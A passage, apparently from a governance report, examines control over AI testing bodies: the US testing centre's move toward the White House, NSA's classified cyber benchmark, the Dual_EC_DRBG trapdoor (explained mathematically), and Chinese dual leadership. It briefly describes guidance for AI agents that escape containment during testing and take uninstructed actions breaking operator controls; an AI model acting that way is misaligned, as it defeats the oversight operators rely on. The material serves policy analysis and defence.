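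The White House didn't deny the report. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy. At least one senator treated Cairncross and Kratsios as the people in charge. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked them to let the centre publish, and sent Lutnick only a copy.

The centre published guidance with the NSA and CISA on 16 October, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The guidance recommends ten practices for companies whose AI agents go out of control during training or testing, as the National Law Review describes. An agent is a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages. The guidance tells companies to restrict what each agent can reach, assume that it will find any gap in its restraints, preserve the records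 if something goes wrong, and verify that containment works before restarting. It also defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's controls.

General advice of this kind is much easier to clear for release than an assessment of one company's model, because it embarrasses nobody in particular and doesn't tell an attacker which model would be most useful. The guidance suggests that the centre could still publish with security agencies as co-authors. But the public no longer received its assessments of named models, such as the one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that it had published on 1 May. The June reports described a pause, but the assessments still hadn't resumed five months later.

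### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In the summer of 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most powerful models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* reports that Lutnick told Anthropic to take the models down because of security concerns. Commerce therefore formally made a decision about what its own testing centre exists to examine. The centre's 2025 list of duties included coordinating with the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, so its findings had an official route to the people who needed them.

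If those findings had shaped the decision, one would expect the centre to have tested the models beforehand, its head to have taken part in the discussions, and the restrictions to have tightened or eased as new results came in. Transformer's account supports only the first of these. The centre seems to have examined the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and Fall was not among them. Four worked for the White House, and the others were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls.

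Fall met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following Monday, but Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued for terms more favourable to the industry. Transformer concludes that the outcome resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president, and that Lutnick apparently had less influence than several others. It also describes the centre as peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

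This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the centre had little influence. Officials could have read its results, found that they confirmed what Anthropic had already told them, and spent their meetings arguing about policy. An outsider would have difficulty distinguishing this from officials not reading the results at all. Another hint that the centre had little influence is that the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that list the British institute's discoveries list none by the American centre, although it may have reported some privately.

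The centre's weak influence doesn't by itself show who controlled it, because Commerce could have had complete control of its testers and still ignored them. The case suggests that Commerce acted as an agent for others. The White House and the Treasury pressed Commerce Secretary Lutnick, and he signed. Even a centre completely loyal to Lutnick would have been advising someone who didn't fully control the decision.

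### Staff and reporting lines

The October report said that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to White House decision-making on AI. Neither the officials' names nor the terms of the move are public. Commerce could try to recall the officials if it only lent them out and continued to pay them, but would have to replace them if they became White House employees.

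Gaining three experienced testers would also have helped Cairncross's office considerably. Horizon Launchpad describes the office as having a few dozen staff and a very large mandate, and says that some of its AI specialists had recently left. The move would have been a considerable loss for the testing centre, which had a small budget and no permanent director.

The informal request that the Associated Press described in November was vaguer. The AP's two sources didn't identify the White House office that staff were to report to, and "report" might mean sending results or taking instructions. If staff only sent results, the White House would gain information, but Commerce could still decide what the centre tested and published. If they took instructions, Commerce would have lost much more control. It is hard to tell which happened under an informal arrangement, because there may be no written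 order that an official could cite or a court could read.

The October and November reports may describe the same plan at different stages, but they relied on different sources, including a White House official who defended the move and two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The general claim that the centre was moving towards the White House is more credible than any single detail, because people with different interests agreed on it.

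On 19 November administration officials announced that Cairncross, one of the two reported co-managers, was leaving, after a series of technology outages had put the White House under pressure. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change, who said that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting National Cyber Director. Whether she also inherited a role in managing the centre depends on whether Lutnick had invited Cairncross personally or as National Cyber Director. A statute or written delegation would normally settle that question, but an informal invitation leaves it to whoever is in favour at the time.

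### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That began a 120-day work period, which should end around 12 February 2027.

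Some of the force's work overlaps with the centre's. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on control of AI models and accountability for them. The centre already tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system through which AI companies will warn the government early of breaches and attempts to defeat safeguards. The October guidance, issued a day after the force first met, called for companies to send voluntary reports of AI incidents to the testing centre and the NSA. Unless officials combine these systems, a company whose agent escapes may have three government offices to notify.

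Under its charter, the force advises and coordinates. It reports its findings to the president and the chief of staff, and its first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The White House has released few details, so it is unclear whether the force can direct the centre's tests, see its full results or decide what it publishes. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the centre, it replied with a statement about the force. Officials may now regard the centre as part of the force's work, or they may have preferred not to discuss the centre.

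Clayton's office is unlikely to be the one the centre's staff were asked to report to, because the intelligence director runs a separate agency outside the White House. Kratsios's office or the National Cyber Director's office fits the description better and is consistent with the October report. But if Clayton's force also starts asking the centre for tests, the centre's staff could face demands from the commerce secretary, NIST's director, two White House offices and the intelligence director.

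On 3 December members of the force met six firms that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each firm agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027 each would have minimum internal controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these commitments gives the centre a role. A month earlier, Logan Koepke of the civil rights organisation Upturn had asked what government testing was for if the largest companies were to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. His question appeared in an Associated Press story, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

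### What each official may order

NIST's governing statute gives its functions to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The secretary can therefore set the centre's tasks, approve or refuse its reports, and move its staff, within the budget Congress provides and civil service protections. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director generally supervises the institute. The director can give the centre orders on the same matters, but the secretary can overrule those orders.

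The two White House offices have much less power of their own. Under a 1976 law, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president, helps coordinate federal research and comments on research budgets, but cannot command a Commerce laboratory. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021 to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* notes. The cyber director can recommend changes to agencies' budgets and staffing, but the law creating the office leaves agency heads' existing authority intact and lets the office use another agency's staff only with that agency's consent.

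An instruction from Kratsios or Cairncross would therefore bind the centre only if it carried the president's authority or if Commerce adopted it. This makes Lutnick's reported invitation important, because if he told the centre's director to follow Cairncross's advice on publication, that advice would carry the secretary's authority. Lutnick could withdraw the invitation at any time, and Cairncross's successor would then have to persuade the centre or go to the president.

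The law places some limit on how much authority a secretary can share. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that an agency may take outside advice but, unless Congress allows it, may not let an outside body make a decision that Congress assigned to the agency. That case concerned state regulators, and the rule is less clear between two parts of the federal government. To be safe, Lutnick would have to make the final decisions himself, even if he always followed Cairncross's wishes.

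### Whether a president may direct or only oversee

American lawyers disagree about what happens when the president gives an order on a matter that Congress assigned to someone else. Suppose a law required the commerce secretary to publish AI test results unless publication would endanger national security. The secretary judges a report safe to publish, but the president disagrees and orders the secretary to withhold it.

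Elena Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House and later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that the president would usually be entitled to give that order. She wrote that when Congress gives a power to the head of an executive department, courts should assume it meant to let the president direct how that power is used, unless Congress says otherwise. She assumed the opposite for powers given to independent commissions, because Congress had chosen to keep those bodies at a distance from the president. She also argued on practical grounds that voters know who the president is and that a president can make a slow bureaucracy act.

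Peter Strauss, a law professor at Columbia, took the other side in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). He argued that when a law assigns a decision to a secretary, the secretary has a duty to make it personally, even though the president may ask for reports, argue, coordinate policy across departments and dismiss a secretary who won't listen. Strauss conceded that the difference can be subtle when political allies deal with each other in private, but he thought it still mattered, because an official who owes the president respect will approach a decision differently from one who believes the law requires obedience.

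In the example, the president can get the report withheld on either theory, since a secretary who refuses can be replaced. This is harder on Strauss's theory, because the president has to dismiss the secretary in public, explain why and find a successor whom the Senate will confirm. A president who only mildly disliked the report might therefore let it be released.

This dispute has limited bearing on the centre for now. Congress hasn't told the secretary to publish model assessments, so a secretary who withholds them at the president's request breaks no specific duty. The president's position was even stronger on Mythos and Fable. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on such controls, the secretary acts on the president's behalf, so Strauss's argument would give the secretary little independence. The dispute would matter much more if Congress passed one of the bills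 that would write the centre's duties into law.

Neither theory offers much support for informal control by White House staff. Kagan valued presidential direction partly because it let the public see who was responsible, and Clinton often issued his directives openly. Strauss wanted the named official to take responsibility for the decision. If an unnamed White House office quietly directs the centre's staff, the public can't tell whether the president, the secretary or an adviser made the decision.

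### Interference or coordination

Critics see political interference in these events. A director lost his job within four days, reportedly in part because of where he had worked. The centre's assessments disappeared from public view just as models were becoming more dangerous, and Commerce deleted its description of the testing agreements without explanation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy. He thought this would push aside the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He said decisions with such large public consequences should be explained to the public.

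The administration's defenders can argue that it made sense to involve Cairncross and Kratsios in managing the government's most experienced civilian testers. The June executive order gave several agencies a part in testing, somebody had to stop them from duplicating work or contradicting one another, and both men were already helping to coordinate that policy. According to Transformer, the centre was still testing models in the summer, and officials expected it to play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards. Defenders could add that the centre, whose findings had barely counted in the Mythos decision, might gain from having its people in the White House for the next such decision.

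Defenders also hope that the White House will bring money. Published figures for the centre's current budget differ. The Associated Press uses the $10 million a year that Congress provides. Transformer's figure of about $15 million adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for better government computer systems. Comparisons with Britain differ as a result. The British institute's £66 million, roughly $86 million at about $1.30 to the pound, is 8.6 times the centre's regular budget, or 5.7 times this year's budget with the loan. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

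| | Regular budget only | Including the loan |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, per year | $10 million | $15 million |
| British institute, per year | about $86 million | about $86 million |
| British budget as a multiple | 8.6 | 5.7 |

A third of the centre's money this year is temporary. The White House could help by asking Congress for more, but it hasn't announced any increase since the reported invitation in April. The public assessments are already gone, and the promised benefits of moving closer to the president are still only predicted.

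The two accounts are partly compatible, since an official can want both better coordination and to keep embarrassing results quiet. The evidence so far suggests that by June Commerce had lost or ceded much of its control over the centre's publications, and that the White House had at least a veto over who led it. The evidence that the White House had taken over the choice of tests is much weaker. Critics also fear that officials might alter the findings themselves, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened.

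How the pause ends should help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the centre resumes its assessments once the new testing system is running, and they include unwelcome findings about American companies on good terms with the president, coordination would look like the main motive. If it resumes assessments only of Chinese models, coordination would be hard to accept as the explanation.

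## Control through secrecy and expertise: security agencies and civilian standards bodies

A security agency can control a civilian body simply by knowing things that the civilian body can't check, without dismissing the body's director, borrowing its staff or giving it orders.

Suppose a law makes a civilian body responsible for a technical standard. Its staff don't understand one part of the subject, and a security agency has dozens of people who do. The agency offers a design but tells the staff that the reasoning behind it is secret. They can't verify the design, but they hesitate to refuse it because the agency's advice has been good before, so they approve it. After this happens a few times, everyone expects them to approve whatever the agency sends, and the agency is setting the standard.

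In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed ministry can insist on hard evidence before approving anything. A civilian body dealing with a security agency often can't, because secrecy rules may forbid the agency to show its evidence.

An unusually well-documented case involves NIST, the parent of the American testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect the government's own. In 2006 NIST recommended a random-number generator that NSA had designed and could probably predict. NIST did not withdraw the recommendation until 2014.

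### Who sets security standards

In 1984 President Reagan gave NSA's director a leading role in protecting sensitive government computers, including many that held no classified information. Congress disliked this arrangement, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it gave the civilian agency that became NIST the job of setting security standards for unclassified federal systems. The Act left national security systems to others. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 kept this division.

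Under these laws, the commerce secretary approves NIST's standards and the president can reject or change them, as Steven Lipner of Microsoft explained in an expert report for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. NIST must also consult NSA but doesn't have to take its advice.

Under a 1989 agreement, NIST and NSA set up a joint working group, with half its members from each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies couldn't settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it might go on to the president. NIST couldn't act until the dispute was resolved, so NSA could delay a standard for as long as it kept the dispute going, although Congress had never given it a veto. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer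 scientist who also wrote a report for the Visiting Committee, thought such a veto would have been inappropriate and possibly contrary to the law. The corresponding clause in the 2010 version of the agreement keeps the advance review but doesn't require NIST to wait until a dispute is resolved.

NIST had good reason to listen to NSA, which employed far more cryptographers. Before NIST's predecessor adopted the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, NSA changed some of the standard's internal tables without explaining why and pressed for a key of 56 bits instead of the 64 first proposed. The shorter key cut the number of keys an attacker had to try by a factor of 256. Outside experts were suspicious of both changes. Years later, academics discovered a method of attack and realised that the altered tables protected against it. The shorter key only weakened the standard. Neither accepting nor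 rejecting all of NSA's unexplained advice would have given the civilian body both the improved tables and the longer key.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret value into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can reconstruct the keys and read the messages, however strong the encryption is.

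The Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC_DRBG, relies on two public constants, P and Q. Each is a point on an elliptic curve, and mathematicians have a rule for adding such points together. Adding a point to itself n times is easy. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the answer to n when the numbers are large. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

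1. Multiply P by s, and use the x coordinate of the result as the new secret number, s′.
2. Multiply Q by s′, take the x coordinate, drop its first 16 bits and output the rest.

Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number d such that P = dQ. After seeing one block of output, the eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point s′Q. Multiplying that point by d gives:

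d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

The x coordinate of s′P is the generator's next secret number. The eavesdropper can check the guess against the next block of output and then compute all the generator's later output until someone gives it a fresh secret.

Ordinary multiplication shows the trick on a small scale. This example uses Q = 5, d = 7 and P = 35, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. If the secret number is 47, the output is the remainder of 47 × 5 = 235, which is 33. The next secret is the remainder of 47 × 35 = 1,645, which is 29. An eavesdropper who sees 33 and knows d can multiply 33 by 7 to get 231, which also leaves 29, without learning the 47. Here anyone can find d by dividing 35 by 5, but with points on a large elliptic curve, only someone who had made one constant from the other would be likely to know d.

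If someone picks P and Q at random, nobody knows d and this attack is impossible. Constants with a hidden relation look exactly like random ones, so the only protection is to know how they were made.

### The warnings

NSA proposed Dual_EC to X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry on which both NSA and NIST sat. NIST then based its own guidance on the committee's draft. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, recounts that NIST staff asked about the origin of Dual_EC's constants in October 2004. The reply, which came through a company called Cygnacom, was that NSA had said not to talk about it.

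In January 2005 two cryptographers filed a patent application that described how constants like these could contain an "escrow key", and how to avoid one. Members of the X9 committee knew of the problem that year. In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was also slightly biased, a serious fault in a random number generator. Dropping more bits from each output would have reduced the bias, but NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. The fix would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of guesses an eavesdropper must try. With 80 bits missing instead of 16, that number would be about a trillion trillion.

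NIST published the generator in 2006 as one of four approved designs. It responded to the trapdoor by letting companies generate their own constants, but it recommended NSA's, and companies that wanted NIST to validate their products had to include NSA's constants. More than 50 validated products eventually contained the generator, and NIST knew of nobody who had sought validation for different constants.

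Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the possible trapdoor at a major cryptography conference in 2007. After the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

NIST staff later told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to approve a design that could have one. NIST needed NSA's help to answer the first question but could have answered the second from published mathematics. NIST's ignorance therefore explains only part of what happened. It had hard evidence on the point that mattered most and still deferred, partly because it thought a trapdoor unlikely and partly because the Defense Department was already using the generator.

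In September 2013 news organisations reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, these reports claimed that NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor into the random number generator Dual_EC. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. NIST dropped Dual_EC from the draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

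The direct damage was probably limited. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) noted that few people used the generator because experts had long distrusted it, although some versions of a widely sold encryption library used it by default. NIST's reputation suffered more, because people could now question every other standard NSA had helped write.

### What the 2014 review changed

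NIST's director asked the agency's Visiting Committee, a standing group of outside advisers, to investigate. The committee recruited seven experts, who wrote separate reports, and in July 2014 it unanimously adopted its own recommendations. It said that NIST may seek NSA's advice but must be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. It also told NIST to hire more cryptographers, run open competitions where it could, and ask for changes to the consultation requirement wherever the requirement kept NIST from developing the best standards.

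Felten found that NIST had deferred extensively to NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and its overworked staff had concentrated on the designs they understood. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief risk officer, pointed to an insular group of experts and poor record-keeping. Ronald Rivest of MIT suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, with at least two for each standard. He also wanted NIST to ask NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any other standard. If NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to replace every standard in which NSA had played a significant part, unless the standard had an acceptable mathematical proof of security.

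The experts disagreed about who should settle disputes between NIST and NSA. Lipner wanted NIST to take them to the White House, where officials could weigh intelligence against trade and national reputation. Richey advised against appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. Her caution seems justified, because NIST's value depends on foreigners trusting its standards. A White House official might reasonably accept a weaker standard in exchange for an intelligence advantage, but nobody abroad would then have a reason to use the standard.

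Secrecy also limited the review. The experts couldn't see NIST's correspondence with NSA until NSA had cleared it, and NSA sent nobody to their main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he couldn't tell whether NSA had pressured NIST's staff.

By the time of the review, NIST had hired an elliptic-curve specialist, and it said it would acknowledge all NSA contributions to its standards. NIST (2015) sent the committee a formal reply the following February. NIST's next big project followed the committee's preference for open competitions. In 2016 it invited designs for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and after years of public attempts to break them, it published its first standards in 2024. NIST still had a legal duty to consult NSA, but it was better able to judge the advice, and more outsiders could tell it when the advice was bad.

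### What NSA intended

The documents show that NSA proposed the generator, supplied the constants, told NIST that it had produced them in a secure, classified way, and argued against the fix for the bias. Felten quotes a leaked document that describes an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards.

No public document shows that NSA kept the number d, so the claim that it planted a trapdoor is an inference. Felten considered it highly likely and Rivest almost certain. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm, and emphasized bad procedure.

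A deliberate trapdoor explains NSA's behaviour better than habitual secrecy does. If NSA had chosen the constants at random and kept its method secret out of habit, it could easily have ended the suspicion by helping NIST to choose new ones in public. Instead, it defended the old constants as a way to protect existing investments. Preneel thought this a very weak argument, because two devices can communicate while using different random-number generators. In 2015 NSA's research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor, but he didn't say that NSA had planted one.

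NSA's intent matters little to the question of control. Even if the constants were random, NIST endorsed them at NSA's request without being able to check them.

### The classified benchmark for AI

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a central role in testing AI. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) called for a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence.

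| Task | Who does it | Commerce's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified benchmark | The Treasury, NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Make the "determination" about the threshold | NSA's director | None stated |
| Decide whether a given model is covered | "The Federal Government", or NSA's director on a broader reading | None stated |
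| Examine the model before release | "The Federal Government" | None stated |
| Choose the partners who get early access | The developer and "the Federal Government" | None stated |

Before making the determination, NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The list doesn't include Commerce. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final determination belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. It also says NSA leads the group that builds the benchmark, but the order names no leader and lists the Treasury first.

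The order does not make clear how much NSA's director decides. It gives the director "such a determination" right after telling the agencies to determine the threshold, so the phrase may cover only the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* interprets it as also giving the director the final decision on each model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) puts the phrase in the plural, which suggests a series of decisions. The threshold-only reading fits the grammar better. In practice the difference may be small, because whoever judges a particular model will need the classified benchmark and have to apply NSA's threshold.

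The order never mentions the testing centre. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so the president kept it from leading this benchmark by making the benchmark classified. The other agencies must consult NIST's director, who could pass on the centre's views. The order also leaves intact any authority that the law gives to a department. This protects NIST more than it protects the centre, which has no statute of its own.

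Commerce can still run its own tests of models. In late July, NIST launched a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But the centre's public assessments had been halted since June, and the government's main judgement about dangerous hacking ability was moving into a process that the public couldn't see.

### What the government has published

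The White House said it had finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), an official said only that talks on the next steps were under way.

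Later that month NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but didn't say which companies were taking part. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even acknowledge a review. OpenAI was the only participant to come forward. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

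An outsider therefore can't tell whether the benchmark is demanding or trivial, or whether any model has failed to reach the threshold. By contrast, NIST published the design of Dual_EC, and independent researchers found both of its faults by reading it. NIST ignored this evidence for years, but could have acted on it. Independent researchers can't look for faults this way in a benchmark that nobody outside the government may read.

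The comparison has limits. NSA can't use a benchmark to weaken every product that follows it, as it could with an encryption standard. Developers also know their own models well and can compare the government's verdict with their own tests if the agencies share enough of the assessment. The order directs the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

### Where Commerce could disagree

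Commerce has its clearest chance to influence the benchmark while the agencies are building it, because they have to consult the department. NIST's specialists could argue that a task doesn't resemble a real attack, or that the testers gave a model too little time to show what it could do. They need to see the tasks and some results to make such arguments.

Setting the threshold is partly a policy decision. NSA knows more than Commerce about how attacks succeed, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk justifies delaying a useful product by a month. Commerce could help judge that without access to secret information. But the order gives Commerce no part in the director's determination, so its views matter only if the director chooses to hear them or if they shaped the benchmark earlier.

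NSA also has a conflict of interest in setting the threshold, as it did over encryption standards. It breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. A lower threshold would let NSA see more models early. The order promises developers limits on how the government uses their models, and there is no public evidence that NSA has set the threshold to suit itself. But Commerce can't easily tell whether a low threshold reflects danger or NSA's wish to see more models.

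Once NSA reports a result, Commerce's ability to question it depends on how much detail Commerce receives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 30. Twelve of the tasks depend on software flaws that NSA has discovered and wants to keep secret. A model solves 34 tasks, of which 28 are ordinary and six are secret.

If NSA reports only that the model is covered, Commerce has no evidence with which to dispute the finding. If NIST staff with security clearances can rerun the 88 ordinary tasks, they can confirm the 28, work out that the verdict depends on at least two of the secret tasks, and ask to examine those. Commerce would then have to trust NSA about only a few tasks rather than the whole verdict.

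### Secrecy and partial disclosure

There is a serious case for keeping the benchmark secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help someone else do the same. Published tasks also lose their value as tests, because developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. And NSA can probably design more realistic attacks than any civilian agency. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the framework's main use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and that it would want to keep this private anyway.

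The same article points out that private companies know far more than the government about AI safety. NSA had an overwhelming advantage over NIST in elliptic curves, but its advantage in AI is probably more in hacking than in understanding models. NIST could get much of the expertise it lacks from companies and universities if it had the money and was free to share the problem with them.

Some civilian staff already hold clearances, and more could get them. Cleared staff could check secret results, which would give the commerce secretary informed advisers who don't work for NSA. But they couldn't tell the public what they had seen, and their clearances wouldn't settle who else may inspect a classified process.

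The government could also publish some parts of the process and keep others secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing advanced models before release is reasonable, and compares it to export controls. For decades, those rules have set public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer speed, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests publishing the hacking abilities that trigger a review, or a limit on computing power that would serve as a first screen. A developer might try to keep a model just below a public limit, but officials could revise the limit as they learned more.

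FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with the testing centre. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale withheld the questions so that models couldn't learn them, but published results from about 30 advanced models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous. Readers can learn about the risk without getting dangerous instructions, but they have to trust Scale and the centre about the quality of the questions.

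Lipner proposed a similar rule for encryption in 2014. NIST could consider a classified NSA evaluation of a standard, but should still publish an unclassified evaluation with consistent results. Under such a rule for AI, NIST would test each model on tasks it could describe publicly. However, requiring consistency could let NSA block the public evaluation by disagreeing with it. NIST would have more control if it could publish its own result and state that the classified one differed.

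Even if the government announced only how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold, without naming them, outsiders could see whether any model had ever passed the benchmark.

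## Control through dual leadership and cover names: China

In China, many public bodies have two superiors by design. A city's market regulation bureau, for example, belongs to both the city government, which is responsible for everything in its territory, and a national system of market regulators headquartered in Beijing. Officials call the vertical line from Beijing a *tiao*, or strip, and the territorial authority a *kuai*, or block. These officials know about both superiors and have rules for dealing with them. But some bodies have a superior that the public isn't supposed to know about, and China's best-known centre for testing information technology is probably one of them.

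### Who can give a binding order

The political scientist Kenneth Lieberthal explained in his textbook *Governing China* that officials know which superior to obey by the type of relation it has with their body. A superior with a leadership relation (*lingdao guanxi*) can give the body binding orders. A superior with only a professional guidance relation (*yewu guanxi*) can send advice, technical instructions and requests, which the body may decline. Under dual leadership, both superiors can give orders, and the rules usually give one of them priority.

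A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. If they disagree, they have to bargain or take the dispute to a common superior, such as the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Communist Party's leadership.

Suppose a city government leads an AI testing centre, and the industry ministry in Beijing guides it. The ministry asks the centre to publish a critical report on a model made by the city's largest employer. The city government, which pays the staff and decides their promotions, tells the centre to wait. The centre can ignore the ministry's request without breaking any rule, because the ministry only guides it.

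Beijing has tried to reduce this kind of local protection. Mertha (2005), in *China's “Soft” Centralization*, studied reforms that moved control of several regulatory agencies from city and county governments to provincial offices. A mayor could no longer punish inspectors by cutting their budget. But Beijing did not take over the provincial offices, so provinces gained much of the control that cities lost. Mertha concluded that the reforms had only partly met their goals, and that the divisions encouraging corruption now ran between agencies instead of between territories.

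The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, seems to have centralised further. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon 2025) reports that the ministry's city bureaus came directly under provincial departments in 2000 and stopped reporting to city governments. It also cites the researcher Edward Schwark, who argues that the party probably put the provincial departments directly under the ministry in 2016. If so, a provincial governor now has little say over the state security officers working in the province.

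### Public and hidden second names

Chinese officials use the phrase "one organisation, two nameplates" for a body with two official names. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, is also the office of a party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping chairs that commission, according to the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021). A 2018 State Council notice describes the CAC and the commission's office as one organisation and lists it among the organs directly under the party's Central Committee.

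The office can use its party name to coordinate ministries on behalf of Xi's commission, and its state name, the CAC, to issue regulations and investigate companies. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts that the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review in July 2021, investigating the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after it raised $4.4 billion in New York. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* adds that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. A foreign company can therefore learn from public sources that this regulator takes its orders from the party.

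Xi's backing didn't give the CAC control of everything it was meant to lead. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the early CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies such as the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The ministry's September 2020 guidance on protecting critical computer networks hardly mentioned the CAC. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo, introducing the text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), took this as a sign that the ministry had gained significant ground. The CAC kept its security reviews of technology purchases.

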